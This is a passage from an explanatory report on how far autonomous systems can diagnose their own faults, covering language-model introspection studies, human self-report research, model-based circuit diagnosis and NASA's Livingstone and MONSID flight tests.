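# How far autonomous systems can diagnose their own faults and internal states

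## What it means for a system to diagnose itself

A machine or program diagnoses itself when it makes statements about its own condition. A spacecraft radios down that its thrusters are healthy. The controller of a chemical plant shows a green lamp beside each valve. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers a question and adds that it is 95% sure, or works on software and then reports that all the tests pass. Someone has to decide whether to trust such a report and fire the engine, leave the plant running or ship the software. Checking from outside is often slow or expensive, and for a distant probe it may be impossible, so the decision frequently rests on the self-report alone.

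Two groups of researchers study self-diagnosis, mostly separately. Engineers have studied the diagnosis of physical systems for decades and have a more settled vocabulary. Research on what language models report about themselves is only a few years old and has borrowed more from psychology than from engineering.

### Faults, failures and alarms

*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control, defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of some property of a system from its standard condition. A failure is a permanent interruption of the system's ability to do its job, and a symptom is a change in something observable. If a refrigerator's door seal tears, the tear is the fault, and the symptom is that the compressor runs for more of each hour than it used to. The refrigerator has not failed, because the food is still cold,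 and it may not fail until the weather gets hot.

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, place an error between a fault and a failure. An error is a part of the system's state that has gone wrong and may later disrupt the service the system delivers. A fault that has not yet caused an error is dormant, like a refrigerator's burnt-out defrost heater between two defrost cycles. A diagnoser (whatever produces the statement about the system's condition) is useful mainly before the failure, because a warning afterwards comes too late.

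Diagnosis consists of three jobs: detecting that something is wrong, locating it, and saying what kind of fault it is. If a warning lamp reads only "fault", the repairer still has to do the last two. Long compressor hours are enough to detect a fault but not to locate it, because a torn seal, a refrigerant leak and a door left ajar all have the same effect on the compressor. A switch in the door frame would rule out the open door, and a pressure gauge on the refrigerant line would identify the leak. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, an engineering overview, states that a few more measurements greatly improve the chances of distinguishing faults. It also separates abrupt faults, which appear in one step, from incipient ones, which develop gradually. IFAC uses slightly different terms, with "isolation" covering both the kind and location of a fault, and "identification" covering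 its size and how it changes over time.

A diagnoser can raise a false alarm, as when the refrigerator beeps though everything in it is working, or miss a fault, as when the seal is torn and the control panel doesn't show it. Some missed faults do limited harm. If the panel misses the tear but warns of a blocked fan, and the owner calls a repairer because of that warning, the repairer has a fair chance of finding the tear.

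If a refrigerator's temperature sensor sticks at 4 °C, the controller never starts the compressor, and the food spoils while the panel, which reads the same sensor, still shows 4 °C. In this report, a silent failure is a missed fault during which the system reports that it is healthy or reports nothing. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that stops delivering any output, and their nearest term for the refrigerator's case is "unsignaled failure".

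### How a language model produces a statement about itself

A language model's software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the numbers it receives and adds the result to them, so the state at any depth equals the starting numbers plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. The last layer's output gives a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a few hundred words takes a few hundred runs. The model generates a statement of confidence such as "I am 95% sure" in the same way as the answer it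 refers to.

Each layer's computation depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how a training algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and uses tools.

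Both stages shape what the model outputs about itself. The text collection contains many descriptions people have written of their own thoughts and doubts, and the later training can teach particular answers to questions about the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, warns that such training data lets a model act like an introspective agent whether or not it is one. A model's fluent talk about its inner states is therefore very weak evidence that it can introspect.

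People ask models for at least four different things under the heading of self-report, and they need different checks.

A model can report how likely its answer is to be right. This is the easiest kind of self-report to test, since anyone with a few hundred questions and an answer key can compare the stated confidence with the share of right answers (the measure known as calibration). A model can also report what is active inside its network, such as whether some concept is present in the activations. No answer key exists for these reports, so researchers make one by planting a known pattern in the activations and asking the model what it detects. A third kind of report explains why the model answered as it did. This is a causal claim, which researchers can check by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the answer changes. Finally, a model can report what it did in a task, such as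 which files it edited and whether it ran the tests. A log is usually enough to check this, provided that someone keeps one and the model cannot alter it.

Accuracy in one kind of self-report does not carry over to another. For example, a model could state its confidence very accurately and still give invented reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of experiments on several of these kinds of report, finds mixed results on access to inner states.

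### Who wrote the self-model

A spacecraft's diagnoser is usually a separate piece of software. Engineers wrote it and gave it a model of the craft that specifies which valve feeds which thruster and what pressure to expect when the valve is open. Other engineers can read, dispute and correct that model. Old rule-based programs were also open to inspection. Barez and colleagues cite MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system with a built-in explanation facility, as the kind of system that can display the exact rule it executed.

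In a language model, the same network does the task and describes itself. Nobody wrote that description, and any self-model the network contains is a by-product of training. Barez and colleagues write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." This makes the word "fault" harder to apply. A torn door seal is a fault because it deviates from the manufacturer's drawing, but no such drawing exists for a model's correct weights. In practice, people tend to infer a fault in a language model from bad behaviour, so they lose much of the time between fault and failure in which they could have acted.

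A network can contain information about its own state without that information reaching its reports, much as a refrigerator's sensor can work without being wired to the display panel. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that planted pain-related activation patterns in language models. (Whether a model feels anything is a separate question.) The patterns changed the model's behaviour, and the experimenters could still detect them at the point where the answer formed. With training, the model could name them without error. But when simply asked while a pattern was present, the model reported it no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

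The difference between spacecraft and language models is one of degree, because a spacecraft's diagnostic software may share a processor, power supply and sensors with the equipment it monitors, and a developer can add a separate monitor to a language model. But a spacecraft engineer starts with a written model of the equipment and has to look for hidden connections, while a language model's user starts with one undivided network and no written model of it.

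### The human precedent

People also use the same brain to think and to describe their thinking, and psychologists have tested how accurate those descriptions are. The classic paper is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In its best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, researchers asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so any difference in quality that a shopper named could not have been real. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. When asked for their reasons, no one mentioned position, and when the interviewer suggested that it might have influenced them, virtually everyone denied it, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer".

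Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation judge what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. They might cite knit or weave as a reason for liking stockings, but not a place on the table, which is an implausible reason. If this is right, an outsider should come up with the same reasons, and another of their experiments supports this. They had 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run*, some with and some without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage did not detectably change how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it reported that it had increased the impact. Those who had not read it predicted, to nearly the same extent, that it would have done so.

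Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not show that people could *never* report such processes correctly. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they admitted that their own predictions about what would influence whom were no better. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stocking case tests knowledge of what caused a decision, whereas introspection concerns the deciding itself. That objection may defend introspection as philosophers understand it, but it does not help someone who asked for the reasons in order to learn the causes.

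The stronger counterevidence is experimental. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine respects, such as size and traffic noise, and then state how much weight they had given to each. The researchers inferred the actual weights from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a second; with films in place of homes, it fell to 0.57. The researchers also showed each participant's choices to an observer, whom they paid to guess the weights. The observers were less accurate than the participants, so the participants were drawing on more than their visible behaviour.

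The two sets of results are compatible because the home-hunters were deliberately weighing size and noise, while the shoppers had no reason to suspect that position mattered. Human self-report seems to be good for some influences and nearly useless for others, and people sound equally sure in both cases. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by comparing the speaker with an outside observer, and they now apply this comparison to language models.

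### Three questions for any self-report

A system's report on itself must depend on the state it describes, so that the report would change if the state did. A display stuck at 4 °C fails this test, even though it is correct whenever the refrigerator happens to be at 4 °C. Lindsey notes that a language model may likewise describe itself accurately as "a transformer-based language model" because it learned that phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) repeats a subtler concern, that a model might form a parallel structure that coincides with the state and base its report on that structure instead.

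Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own state that isn't available to others. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which other people must infer from a person's face or words but the hungry person doesn't have to. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a language model needs at least this kind of access to count as introspecting, and they find the present evidence insufficient. For practical purposes, a model's report can be useful without privileged access if it depends on what the model did, as it does when the model rereads its log before reporting. Without that dependence, the report stays accurate only under normal conditions, when people need it least.

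A single accuracy percentage can mislead. If a machine develops a fault on one day in a thousand, a warning lamp that is always green is right 99.9% of the time but misses every fault. The person relying on the lamp needs to know both the share of faults it misses and the share of healthy days on which it raises an alarm. Even a report that passes the test of dependence may do poorly on these measures. In Lindsey's experiments, the best models detected and correctly named a planted concept on about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings. This is evidence of a real link between state and report, despite a miss rate of about 80%.

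A fault can also affect the part of the system that diagnoses it. The stuck sensor did its damage because the controller and the panel both relied on it. Avižienis and colleagues call faults related when they have a common cause, and warn that such faults tend to produce errors that the checking mechanism cannot tell apart. An engineer can trace a spacecraft's shared parts on a diagram, but with a language model it is safer to assume that everything is shared. If training has left the wrong date for a battle in the weights, the model uses those same weights to answer "are you sure?", and may well reply with a confident yes. A record of past accuracy is of limited help, because it may come almost entirely from times when the diagnoser was working properly.

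## How to derive a diagnosis from a model of the system

An engineer who has a written model of a machine can deduce what may be wrong with it without any record of how such machines have failed before. The model only has to state how each part behaves when it works and how the parts connect. The engineer assumes that every part works, uses the model to predict what the sensors should read, and compares the prediction with the readings. If they disagree, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, and the engineer then has to find out which.

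Two papers in the same 1987 volume of *Artificial Intelligence* set out this method, which engineers call consistency-based diagnosis. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) supplied the definitions and proofs. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described a working program and added probabilities. Reiter contrasts the method with programs such as MYCIN, whose rules encode experts' knowledge of which symptoms go with which causes. Such rules are of little use for a machine that nobody has run before, which includes most spacecraft because they are one of a kind.

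### A circuit with one wrong output

Both papers work through the same small circuit, in which three multipliers feed two adders. Its inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3. Multiplier M1 outputs X = A × C, M2 outputs Y = B × D, and M3 outputs Z = C × E. Adder A1 then outputs F = X + Y, and A2 outputs G = Y + Z. Every multiplier should produce 6, so F and G should both be 12. G reads 12, but F reads 10.

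The prediction that F would be 12 assumed that M1, M2 and A1 were all working. The prediction was wrong, so they cannot all be working. A set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations, is called a conflict, and {M1, M2, A1} is the first one here.

A second conflict is easy to miss because it depends on G, the output that is correct. This conflict doesn't assume that M2 works, so we derive Y from G instead. If M3 works, Z is 6. If A2 also works, Y must be 6, because Y and Z add up to G, which is 12. If M1 and A1 work too, X is 6 and F should be 12. But F is 10, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict.

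Whatever has really gone wrong must include at least one part from each conflict. M1 belongs to both, so a fault in M1 alone could account for the readings, and the same is true of A1. M2 belongs only to the first conflict and needs a partner from the second, either M3 or A2. (M2 together with M1 would also do, but M1 is enough without it.) That leaves four minimal candidates, and each of them implies particular values on the internal wires:

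| Candidate | What would have to be happening | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {M1} | M1 produces 4 instead of 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| {A1} | A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {M2, M3} | M2 produces 4, and M3 produces 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| {M2, A2} | M2 produces 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Reiter defined a diagnosis as a minimal set of components that can be assumed abnormal, with all others normal, while remaining consistent with the system description and the observations. He proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, meaning the minimal sets that share at least one component with every conflict. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) calls this link the hitting-set property. Because of this property, a program can search for conflicts, which are often few and small, instead of testing every combination of faults.

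Five components allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of working and broken parts, and the two readings rule out only five of them: no fault at all, M2 alone, M3 alone, A2 alone, and M3 with A2. Each of the other 27 contains at least one of the four minimal candidates, possibly along with other broken parts whose faults the readings do not reveal. A program can therefore store only the minimal candidates without losing information, and for a machine with a hundred parts it could not store the full list anyway.

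### Choosing between the candidates

Suppose that each part has a 1% chance of being broken, independently of the others. The chance that M1 is broken and the other four parts work is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. The chance that exactly M2 and M3 are broken is 0.01² × 0.99³, or about 0.000097. The single fault is 99 times likelier. Rescaling the 27 surviving combinations so that they add up to 1 gives M1 and A1 a probability of 0.478 each, with about 4% left for all the multiple faults together. (This treats a combination that merely permits the readings as if it had predicted them, a simplification that de Kleer and Williams say rarely changes how many measurements a diagnosis needs.)

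Measuring X would show whether M1 or A1 is broken, because X is 4 if M1 is broken and 6 if A1 is. Y and Z are 6 in either case, so measuring them would not distinguish the two. The program of de Kleer and Williams chooses measurements by calculating entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each candidate. Entropy is highest when all the candidates are equally likely and approaches zero as one becomes nearly certain, so the best measurement is the one expected to reduce entropy the most. On their scale, where 0 is ideal and 1 means that the measurement gives no information, X scores 0.28, Y 0.94 and Z 0.97.

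In de Kleer and Williams's worked example, X turns out to be 6, which raises the probability of A1 to 0.942. They suggest that diagnosis can stop once a candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 0.9, or higher if a mistake would be serious. A technician who stopped at 0.9 here would replace A1, a working adder. They had set up the example so that M2 produced 2 too little and A2 added 2 too much, and the two errors cancelled at G. The next measurement, Y = 4, proves that M2 is broken and that at least one other part is too. Measuring Z = 6 then raises the probability of {M2, A2} to 0.970. The earlier calculation was still correct, because a candidate with a probability of 94% should be wrong about six times in a hundred.

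The factor of 99 depends heavily on the assumption that faults are independent. If M2 and A2 shared a power supply, one fault there could disable both, and the pair might be as likely to fail together as any single part is to fail. De Kleer and Williams say their approach could cover dependent faults, but only with "voluminous data" on how parts fail together.

### Diagnosing a machine that changes

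The circuit method assumes that a value does not change after it is measured, so it does not cover intermittent faults or parts whose behaviour depends on earlier events. On a spacecraft, valves open and close on command, and few sensors track them because every sensor adds weight. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) points out that sensors are also no more reliable than the hardware they measure, and often less so. Most of the craft's state therefore has to be inferred.

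Livingstone, a NASA program that flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, adapted model-based diagnosis to machines whose components change mode during operation. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes a model that lists the possible modes of each component. A valve, for example, may be open, closed or stuck. Each mode has constraints (a closed valve passes no flow), and transitions specify how commands move the component from one mode to another. A component can also make failure transitions, each with a low probability.

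*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the reasoning with a power switch. The flight software commands the switch off, and Livingstone receives a copy of the command. From the model, Livingstone predicts that the switch will be off and that no current will flow. The sensor measures 0.3 amps, which small programs called monitors convert to the coarse category "non-zero" before passing it to Livingstone. Because this contradicts the prediction, Livingstone searches for the most probable combination of modes that agrees with both the command and the reading, and finds that the switch is still on. It then uses the same model to find a repair, in this case sending the command again.

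The search has to be selective because a fuller spacecraft model may have 150 components with about four states each, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations (Kurien and Nayak, 2000, *Back to the Future for Consistency-based Trajectory Tracking*). Livingstone tries the most probable combinations first. When one proves inconsistent, the program identifies the conflict responsible and rules out every other combination that contains it. Williams and Nayak tested this on seven failures in a simulated craft based on the Saturn probe Cassini. Livingstone checked only 4 to 16 combinations per failure, which took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time. It kept two or three candidates in each case, and Williams and Nayak explain that limited sensing often makes it impossible to settle on one.

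Exact failure probabilities seldom exist for hardware that has never flown. The second version of the program, Livingstone 2, therefore gives each fault a rank, which is a rough order of magnitude for its probability. A higher rank means a less likely fault, and the ranks of independent faults are added together. In *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One*, Hayden, Sweet and Christa report a test on a model of a satellite camera whose lens cover has two position sensors. Livingstone 2 returned two possible diagnoses: either the cover had stuck closed, or both sensors had failed. The second had a higher rank because it required two faults. Hayden and colleagues note that the program often returns both a failed component and failed sensors as competing explanations.

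Livingstone 2 also corrects a weakness in how the first version handled time. That version carried forward a few likely states and discarded the rest. Kurien and Nayak illustrate the problem with the example of a driver unit that relays commands to two valves, assuming for simplicity that the program keeps only one state at each step.

1. The flight software turns the driver on. The driver has in fact failed, but no sensor shows this, so the program keeps the likelier state, in which the driver is on.
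2. The software commands the valves to open. The command never reaches them, but the program now has them open.
3. The pump starts. There is pressure at its outlet and no flow beyond the valves.

A driver failure at the third step would not close valves that were already open, so the only remaining explanation is that both valves shut by themselves at the same moment. With ten valves, all ten would have to shut by themselves at once. Tracking more states only postpones the problem, because Kurien and Nayak can construct a similar example for any fraction of the states that a program tracks.

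Livingstone 2 keeps a history of commands and observations, so it can return to the first step and find the single fault there. A complete history would soon become unmanageable, because each time step would add 13,503 logical clauses to the Deep Space 1 model. The program represents the recent past exactly, the period before that approximately, and the distant past as a summary, so it has the least freedom to revise its oldest conclusions.

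Both versions rank whole histories, and several histories can end in the same state. *Diagnosis as Approximate Belief State Enumeration for Probabilistic Concurrent Constraint Automata* criticises earlier programs for ignoring the additional histories that lead to a state. Suppose that one history, with a probability of 0.3, ends with a valve open, and three others, with a probability of 0.2 each, end with it closed. The most likely single history has the valve open, but the valve is twice as likely to be closed. Kurien and Nayak can disregard this because their ranks represent differences in likelihood so large that no number of less likely histories outweighs a more likely one. This assumption is reasonable when failures are orders of magnitude rarer than normal operation, but not when several failures are about equally common.

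### What each modelling choice costs

An engineer can model only how parts behave when they work, as de Kleer and Williams do, or also model how they fail. A model of normal behaviour alone takes less work to build and covers faults that nobody foresaw, because it treats any departure from normal as a fault. But it locates the faulty part without identifying how the part has failed. It also allows far-fetched explanations. For example, the diagnosis {M2, M3} requires one multiplier's output to be 2 too low and the other's to be exactly 2 too high. The model can't rule this out because it doesn't describe how multipliers fail.

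Fault modes describe how a component behaves when it fails, and they can also show that a component is working. De Kleer and Williams cite an earlier program, SOPHIE, that had a complete list of the ways each component could fail. If none of them matched the readings, the component had to be working. If the list is incomplete, however, this reasoning can lead to the conclusion that a broken component works. Livingstone's models therefore give components an extra "unknown" mode, which is compatible with any behaviour. This makes the diagnosis more ambiguous. When Hayden and colleagues simulated a data gate that had failed in the disabled position, the program returned both that fault and an unknown fault in the same gate as possible diagnoses.

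How many candidates to keep depends partly on computing time and partly on who will use the answer. Flight software that must act within seconds needs one diagnosis, and acting on the top candidate is sensible if the same repair would suit the others. But a user who sees only one candidate cannot tell whether it is nearly certain or no more likely than another, as with M1 and A1 before anyone measures X. A longer list makes this clear but takes more time to compute and may require a person to choose. In their tests on standard circuits, Williams and Nayak stopped after ten candidates, or earlier if the next was 100 times less likely than the first.

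Livingstone's coarse categories make its models quick to write and tolerant of small errors. Bernard and colleagues note that such a model can identify a failed thruster just from the direction in which the spacecraft is drifting off its orientation. It cannot calculate how well the craft would fly without that thruster. It can also miss a slow fault that stays within one category. If "normal" pressure runs from 80 to 120 units, the diagnoser still receives "normal" after a leak takes the tank from 118 to 82. Timing is also a problem, because a lens cover that is still moving is neither open nor closed. Hayden and colleagues had to write extra software to allow for such transients and for communication delays.

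A continuous model keeps the numerical values and could track the leak from the start. But measured and predicted values never match exactly, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a contradiction. De Kleer and Williams also point out that exact predictions for analogue devices often require solving systems of nonlinear differential equations, and no general method can solve them.

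### What the method guarantees

If the model correctly describes every working part and every connection, the recorded commands, inputs and readings are true, and the program finds every minimal candidate, then at least one candidate consists entirely of broken parts. This is because every conflict contains at least one broken part, so the full set of broken parts includes a part from every conflict, and any set that does so contains a minimal candidate.

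The top-ranked candidate may still be wrong, as the A1 example showed. A machine may also have a fault when the program finds none. Reiter proved that "nothing is broken" is the only diagnosis whenever the observations are consistent with every part working, but they can also be consistent with that when a part has a dormant fault. De Kleer and Williams give the example of an inverter, which should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with its output stuck at 1. Its output is correct as long as its input is 0.

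The condition about finding every candidate matters in practice. A program that overlooks a conflict rules out too little. In the circuit, for example, missing the second conflict would leave a fault in M2 alone on the list. Dropping candidates is riskier, because one of them may be the true one. Lindsey and Pecheur, in *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications*, tested Livingstone on a model of a rocket plane's propulsion system with 535 components. They used the same model to simulate the plane and to diagnose it, so a mismatch between the model and the plane could not cause errors. In one run, a valve stayed open after a command to close. Livingstone detected a problem but returned five candidates, all wrong. Four involved a faulty position sensor, and the fifth an unknown fault in the valve. Lindsey and Pecheur had not found the cause of the error when they wrote, but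 they suspected badly chosen fault ranks in the model, too narrow a search or a bug in Livingstone.

Most of the risk lies in the model and the record of commands. Bernard and colleagues claim only "a guarantee of coverage with respect to the models used". De Kleer and Williams observe that a scientist who finds a mismatch between model and world presumes the world is right and changes the model, whereas a troubleshooter presumes the model is right and looks for a broken part. The readings do not show which presumption is correct. A model that allows every part to fail in unknown ways can fit almost any reading, so errors in the model tend to appear as hardware faults.

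For example, suppose that all five parts of the circuit work, but someone has changed input A from 3 to 2 and the program never received that command. M1 correctly computes 2 × 2 = 4, so F is 10 and G is 12, exactly as before. The program derives the same two conflicts and the same four candidates, and recommends measuring X, which reads 4. A working M1 would produce 6 from the recorded inputs, so the program concludes that M1 is certainly broken, not just probably. Every step of the inference is valid, but the recorded value of A is wrong. A technician who fitted a new M1 would discover the mistake, because F would still read 10.

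## What happened when spacecraft diagnosed themselves in flight

The diagnosis program Livingstone has flown twice, on Deep Space 1 in May 1999 and, in its second version, on the satellite Earth Observing One in 2004 and 2005. Both flights were experiments in which engineers tested the program on simulated faults. The unplanned problems arose in the surrounding software, which Livingstone's model did not describe.

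### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Deep Space 1 carried Livingstone as part of Remote Agent, a program that could run the spacecraft from a short list of goals, such as "thrust for at most 12 hours". A planner turned the goals into a schedule, and an executive sent the commands to carry it out. Livingstone inferred the state of the hardware and suggested repairs. If no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft in a safe state and requested a new plan. According to Bernard and colleagues, Remote Agent controlled the ion engine, the camera, the navigation and attitude-control systems, and a series of power switches.

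*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), an announcement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes four failures that the team simulated. On 17 May, the camera appeared to be stuck on, and Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would keep drawing. The other three failures came on 21 May. First, an electronics unit appeared to fail, and Remote Agent reactivated it. A sensor then gave a false reading, and Remote Agent correctly diagnosed a fault in the sensor rather than in the device it was measuring. Finally, a thruster seemed to be stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to another set of thrusters.

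A real fault occurred between those two days. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, 20 hours into the run, people on the ground realised that Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to stop when it should have. Plan execution appeared to be blocked, but the telemetry (the data a spacecraft radios down) indicated Remote Agent was otherwise healthy.

In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues trace the problem to the executive, which ran several threads, or sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. The programmers had left out a critical section, a stretch of code that one thread must finish before another may interfere. Without it, two threads raced to a certain point, and if the wrong one got there first, each waited for a signal from the other and neither could continue. This had not happened in thousands of such races on the ground.

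The failure was silent, and Livingstone could not detect it because its model described the spacecraft's components, not the executive's threads. The ground team noticed because they knew when the engine should stop. JPL's announcement credits Remote Agent with "diagnosing its own problems" and with providing the clues that led scientists to the bug. Nayak and colleagues describe a more modest role, in which Remote Agent supplied data on request after people had noticed the missed shutdown. The team collected this data through the executive's facility for direct commands.

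The programmers soon had a fix ready, but the managers of Deep Space 1 declined to upload it because nobody had tested it enough. They judged the bug unlikely to recur in a short run and let Remote Agent operate again for six hours on Friday.

A smaller problem appeared during that run, as the ion engine was starting up. Supporting software failed to confirm that it had changed state, and Remote Agent correctly stopped the startup sequence. *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* (Hayden, Sweet and Shulman) attributes the episode to the loss of a critical value from one of the monitors that supply Livingstone with readings. Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state. The mismatch happened to be harmless, and Remote Agent completed the rest of the run.

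The experiment met 100% of its validation objectives, each of which was to demonstrate a capability, such as making a plan on board or detecting, locating and recovering from a failure. It therefore showed that Remote Agent could do these things under real conditions. The two runs together lasted 35 hours and included only four simulated failures, so they could not establish how often Remote Agent would succeed.

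### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One

The next flight test was longer but narrower in scope. Engineers uploaded Livingstone 2 to Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite that had been photographing the Earth since 2000, with a model of the satellite's two imaging instruments and data recorder. Hayden, Sweet and colleagues explain in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* that they left out the attitude-control system, whose behaviour is continuous, and the power system, although it would have been a good test because one fault there affects many other parts. Livingstone 2 only reported its diagnoses and did not command any repairs.

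The team defined 17 test scenarios, two of normal operation and one for each of the 15 faults in the model. They simulated each fault by altering the few readings it would have changed, without touching the equipment. In the initial checkout, a diagnosis counted as a success if the simulated fault was among the candidates and every other candidate was also possible. This standard is fair when the sensors cannot distinguish between the candidates, but it is less strict than requiring the diagnosis to identify the right fault.

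In one scenario, later evidence did settle the diagnosis. Two sensors track the cover of one instrument, one reporting whether it is fully open and the other whether it is fully closed. The team made the "open" sensor report "not fully open" throughout. After the command to open the cover, Livingstone 2 returned two candidate diagnoses, a failed sensor or a cover stuck partway. When the satellite later commanded the cover to close, the other sensor reported that it was fully closed. A stuck cover could not have closed, so the program dropped that candidate and kept the failed sensor.

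Livingstone 2 passed 16 of the 17 scenarios in orbit. The team had expected the one failure because the program had missed the same fault in ground tests. The satellite's software enabled a data gate and disabled it again before the reading "enabled" could reach Livingstone 2. A gate that had never been enabled would have produced the same final reading, so nothing contradicted the assumption that the gate was working.

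Livingstone 2 then monitored normal operations for at least 143 days in total, with the longest run lasting 55 days. No real fault occurred in the parts it modelled. It raised false alarms on two occasions, both times because of the information it had about the satellite's commands.

The first false alarm came while the satellite was taking an image and sending data to the ground at the same time. Livingstone 2 received the recorder's readings but not the transmission commands that had changed them, so it inferred a fault. The team later gave it those commands. The second false alarm came at the end of the 55-day run. The processor was so busy that the software relaying commands to Livingstone 2 fell behind, and the program received a reading that a motor's power was on before it received the command to turn it on. The log shows the two about three-tenths of a second apart.

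Hayden and colleagues write that Livingstone 2 behaved correctly given the information it received, and in their conclusion they describe the 55-day run as free of false alarms. This is a reasonable way to judge the inference software, but an operator deciding whether to act on an alarm relies on the whole chain, including the relay software.

### What 143 quiet days can show

Over those 143 days, a system that never reported a fault would have had a better record than Livingstone 2, which raised false alarms on two occasions. The long test was still useful, because it showed that the software could run for weeks on a busy processor without crashing or disturbing the satellite. It also gave a rough false alarm rate of one occasion every ten weeks. If such alarms arise at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one every three weeks to one every 19 months. This estimate applies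 only to the satellite as it was then operated, because both alarms had specific causes that engineers could remove or make worse.

The 143 days provide no evidence about missed faults, so that evidence has to come from the scenarios. Livingstone 2 successfully diagnosed at least 14 of the 15 simulated faults. Even if those 14 were a random sample of real satellite faults, and we set aside the fifteenth, the tests could not rule out a miss rate of 19%, because a diagnoser with that miss rate would still get 14 in a row right about one time in twenty. In fact, the sample was not random, because the team took the faults from the program's own model. The tests therefore checked whether Livingstone 2 could recognise faults its developers had thought of, but they could not check whether real faults would look like the simulated ones.

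A better test would be to let a diagnoser watch a spacecraft that is actually breaking down, and JPL tried to arrange one.

### MONSID and the loss of ASTERIA

JPL planned to test MONSID, a diagnoser from the company Okean Solutions, on the pointing system of ASTERIA, a small space telescope that was still working after finishing its main mission. *Demonstrating Assurance of Model-Based Fault Diagnosis Systems on an Operational Mission*, a 2020 paper by Nikora, Aleem and colleagues, explains that ASTERIA was attractive for the test because it was near the end of its life, so its parts "are expected to fail". In *Assurance of Model-Based Fault Diagnosis Techniques*, Chung, Nikora and colleagues hoped to watch the pointing system fail as ASTERIA fell out of orbit.

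MONSID uses numerical equations, whereas Livingstone uses coarse categories. Each component in its model has equations that predict the outputs from the inputs, and others that work backwards from the outputs to the inputs. The program checks whether all the values agree within set tolerances. Because a noisy reading can briefly fall outside a tolerance, the program stores its recent results and reports a fault only when enough of them show a disagreement. The model covered the gyroscopes, sun sensors, star tracker, magnetometer and reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn the satellite), among other parts. *On Board Autonomous Health Assessment*, by Mackey, Fesq and colleagues, describes modelling each wheel's speed sensor separately so that the program could distinguish a faulty wheel from a faulty sensor.

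The team first ran MONSID on the ground, using data they had recorded from ASTERIA five times a second. Mackey, Nikora and Kolcio report in *On-Board Autonomous Health Assessment* that MONSID found several brief, harmless faults that nobody had known about. The star tracker had sometimes followed things that were not stars, and the wheels' speed sensors had produced noise and errors. These were real faults, which neither Livingstone flight could offer. But no one had an independent list of ASTERIA's faults, so the number MONSID missed is unknown.

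The data also revealed an error in the model. ASTERIA could turn itself by running current through magnetorquers, coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field, but their effect in flight did not match the prediction of the pointing system's control models. The engineers concluded that the prediction was wrong and replaced it with readings from the satellite's magnetometer. They had to decide whether the fault was in the machine or the model, the choice de Kleer and Williams described, and they had months to do it on the ground. A diagnoser running on board with the old prediction might have reported faults in working coils.

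Mackey, Fesq and colleagues had scheduled the on-board test of the MONSID diagnoser for the first half of 2020. The satellite had been chosen because it was going to fail, but it failed before MONSID was on board. JPL's *Arcsecond Space Telescope Enabling Research in Astrophysics (ASTERIA)* dates the last successful contact to 5 December 2019. The team finished the work on a ground copy of the satellite, where MONSID passed its findings to planning software and the engineers used simulated faults to force changes of plan.

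### What missions use instead

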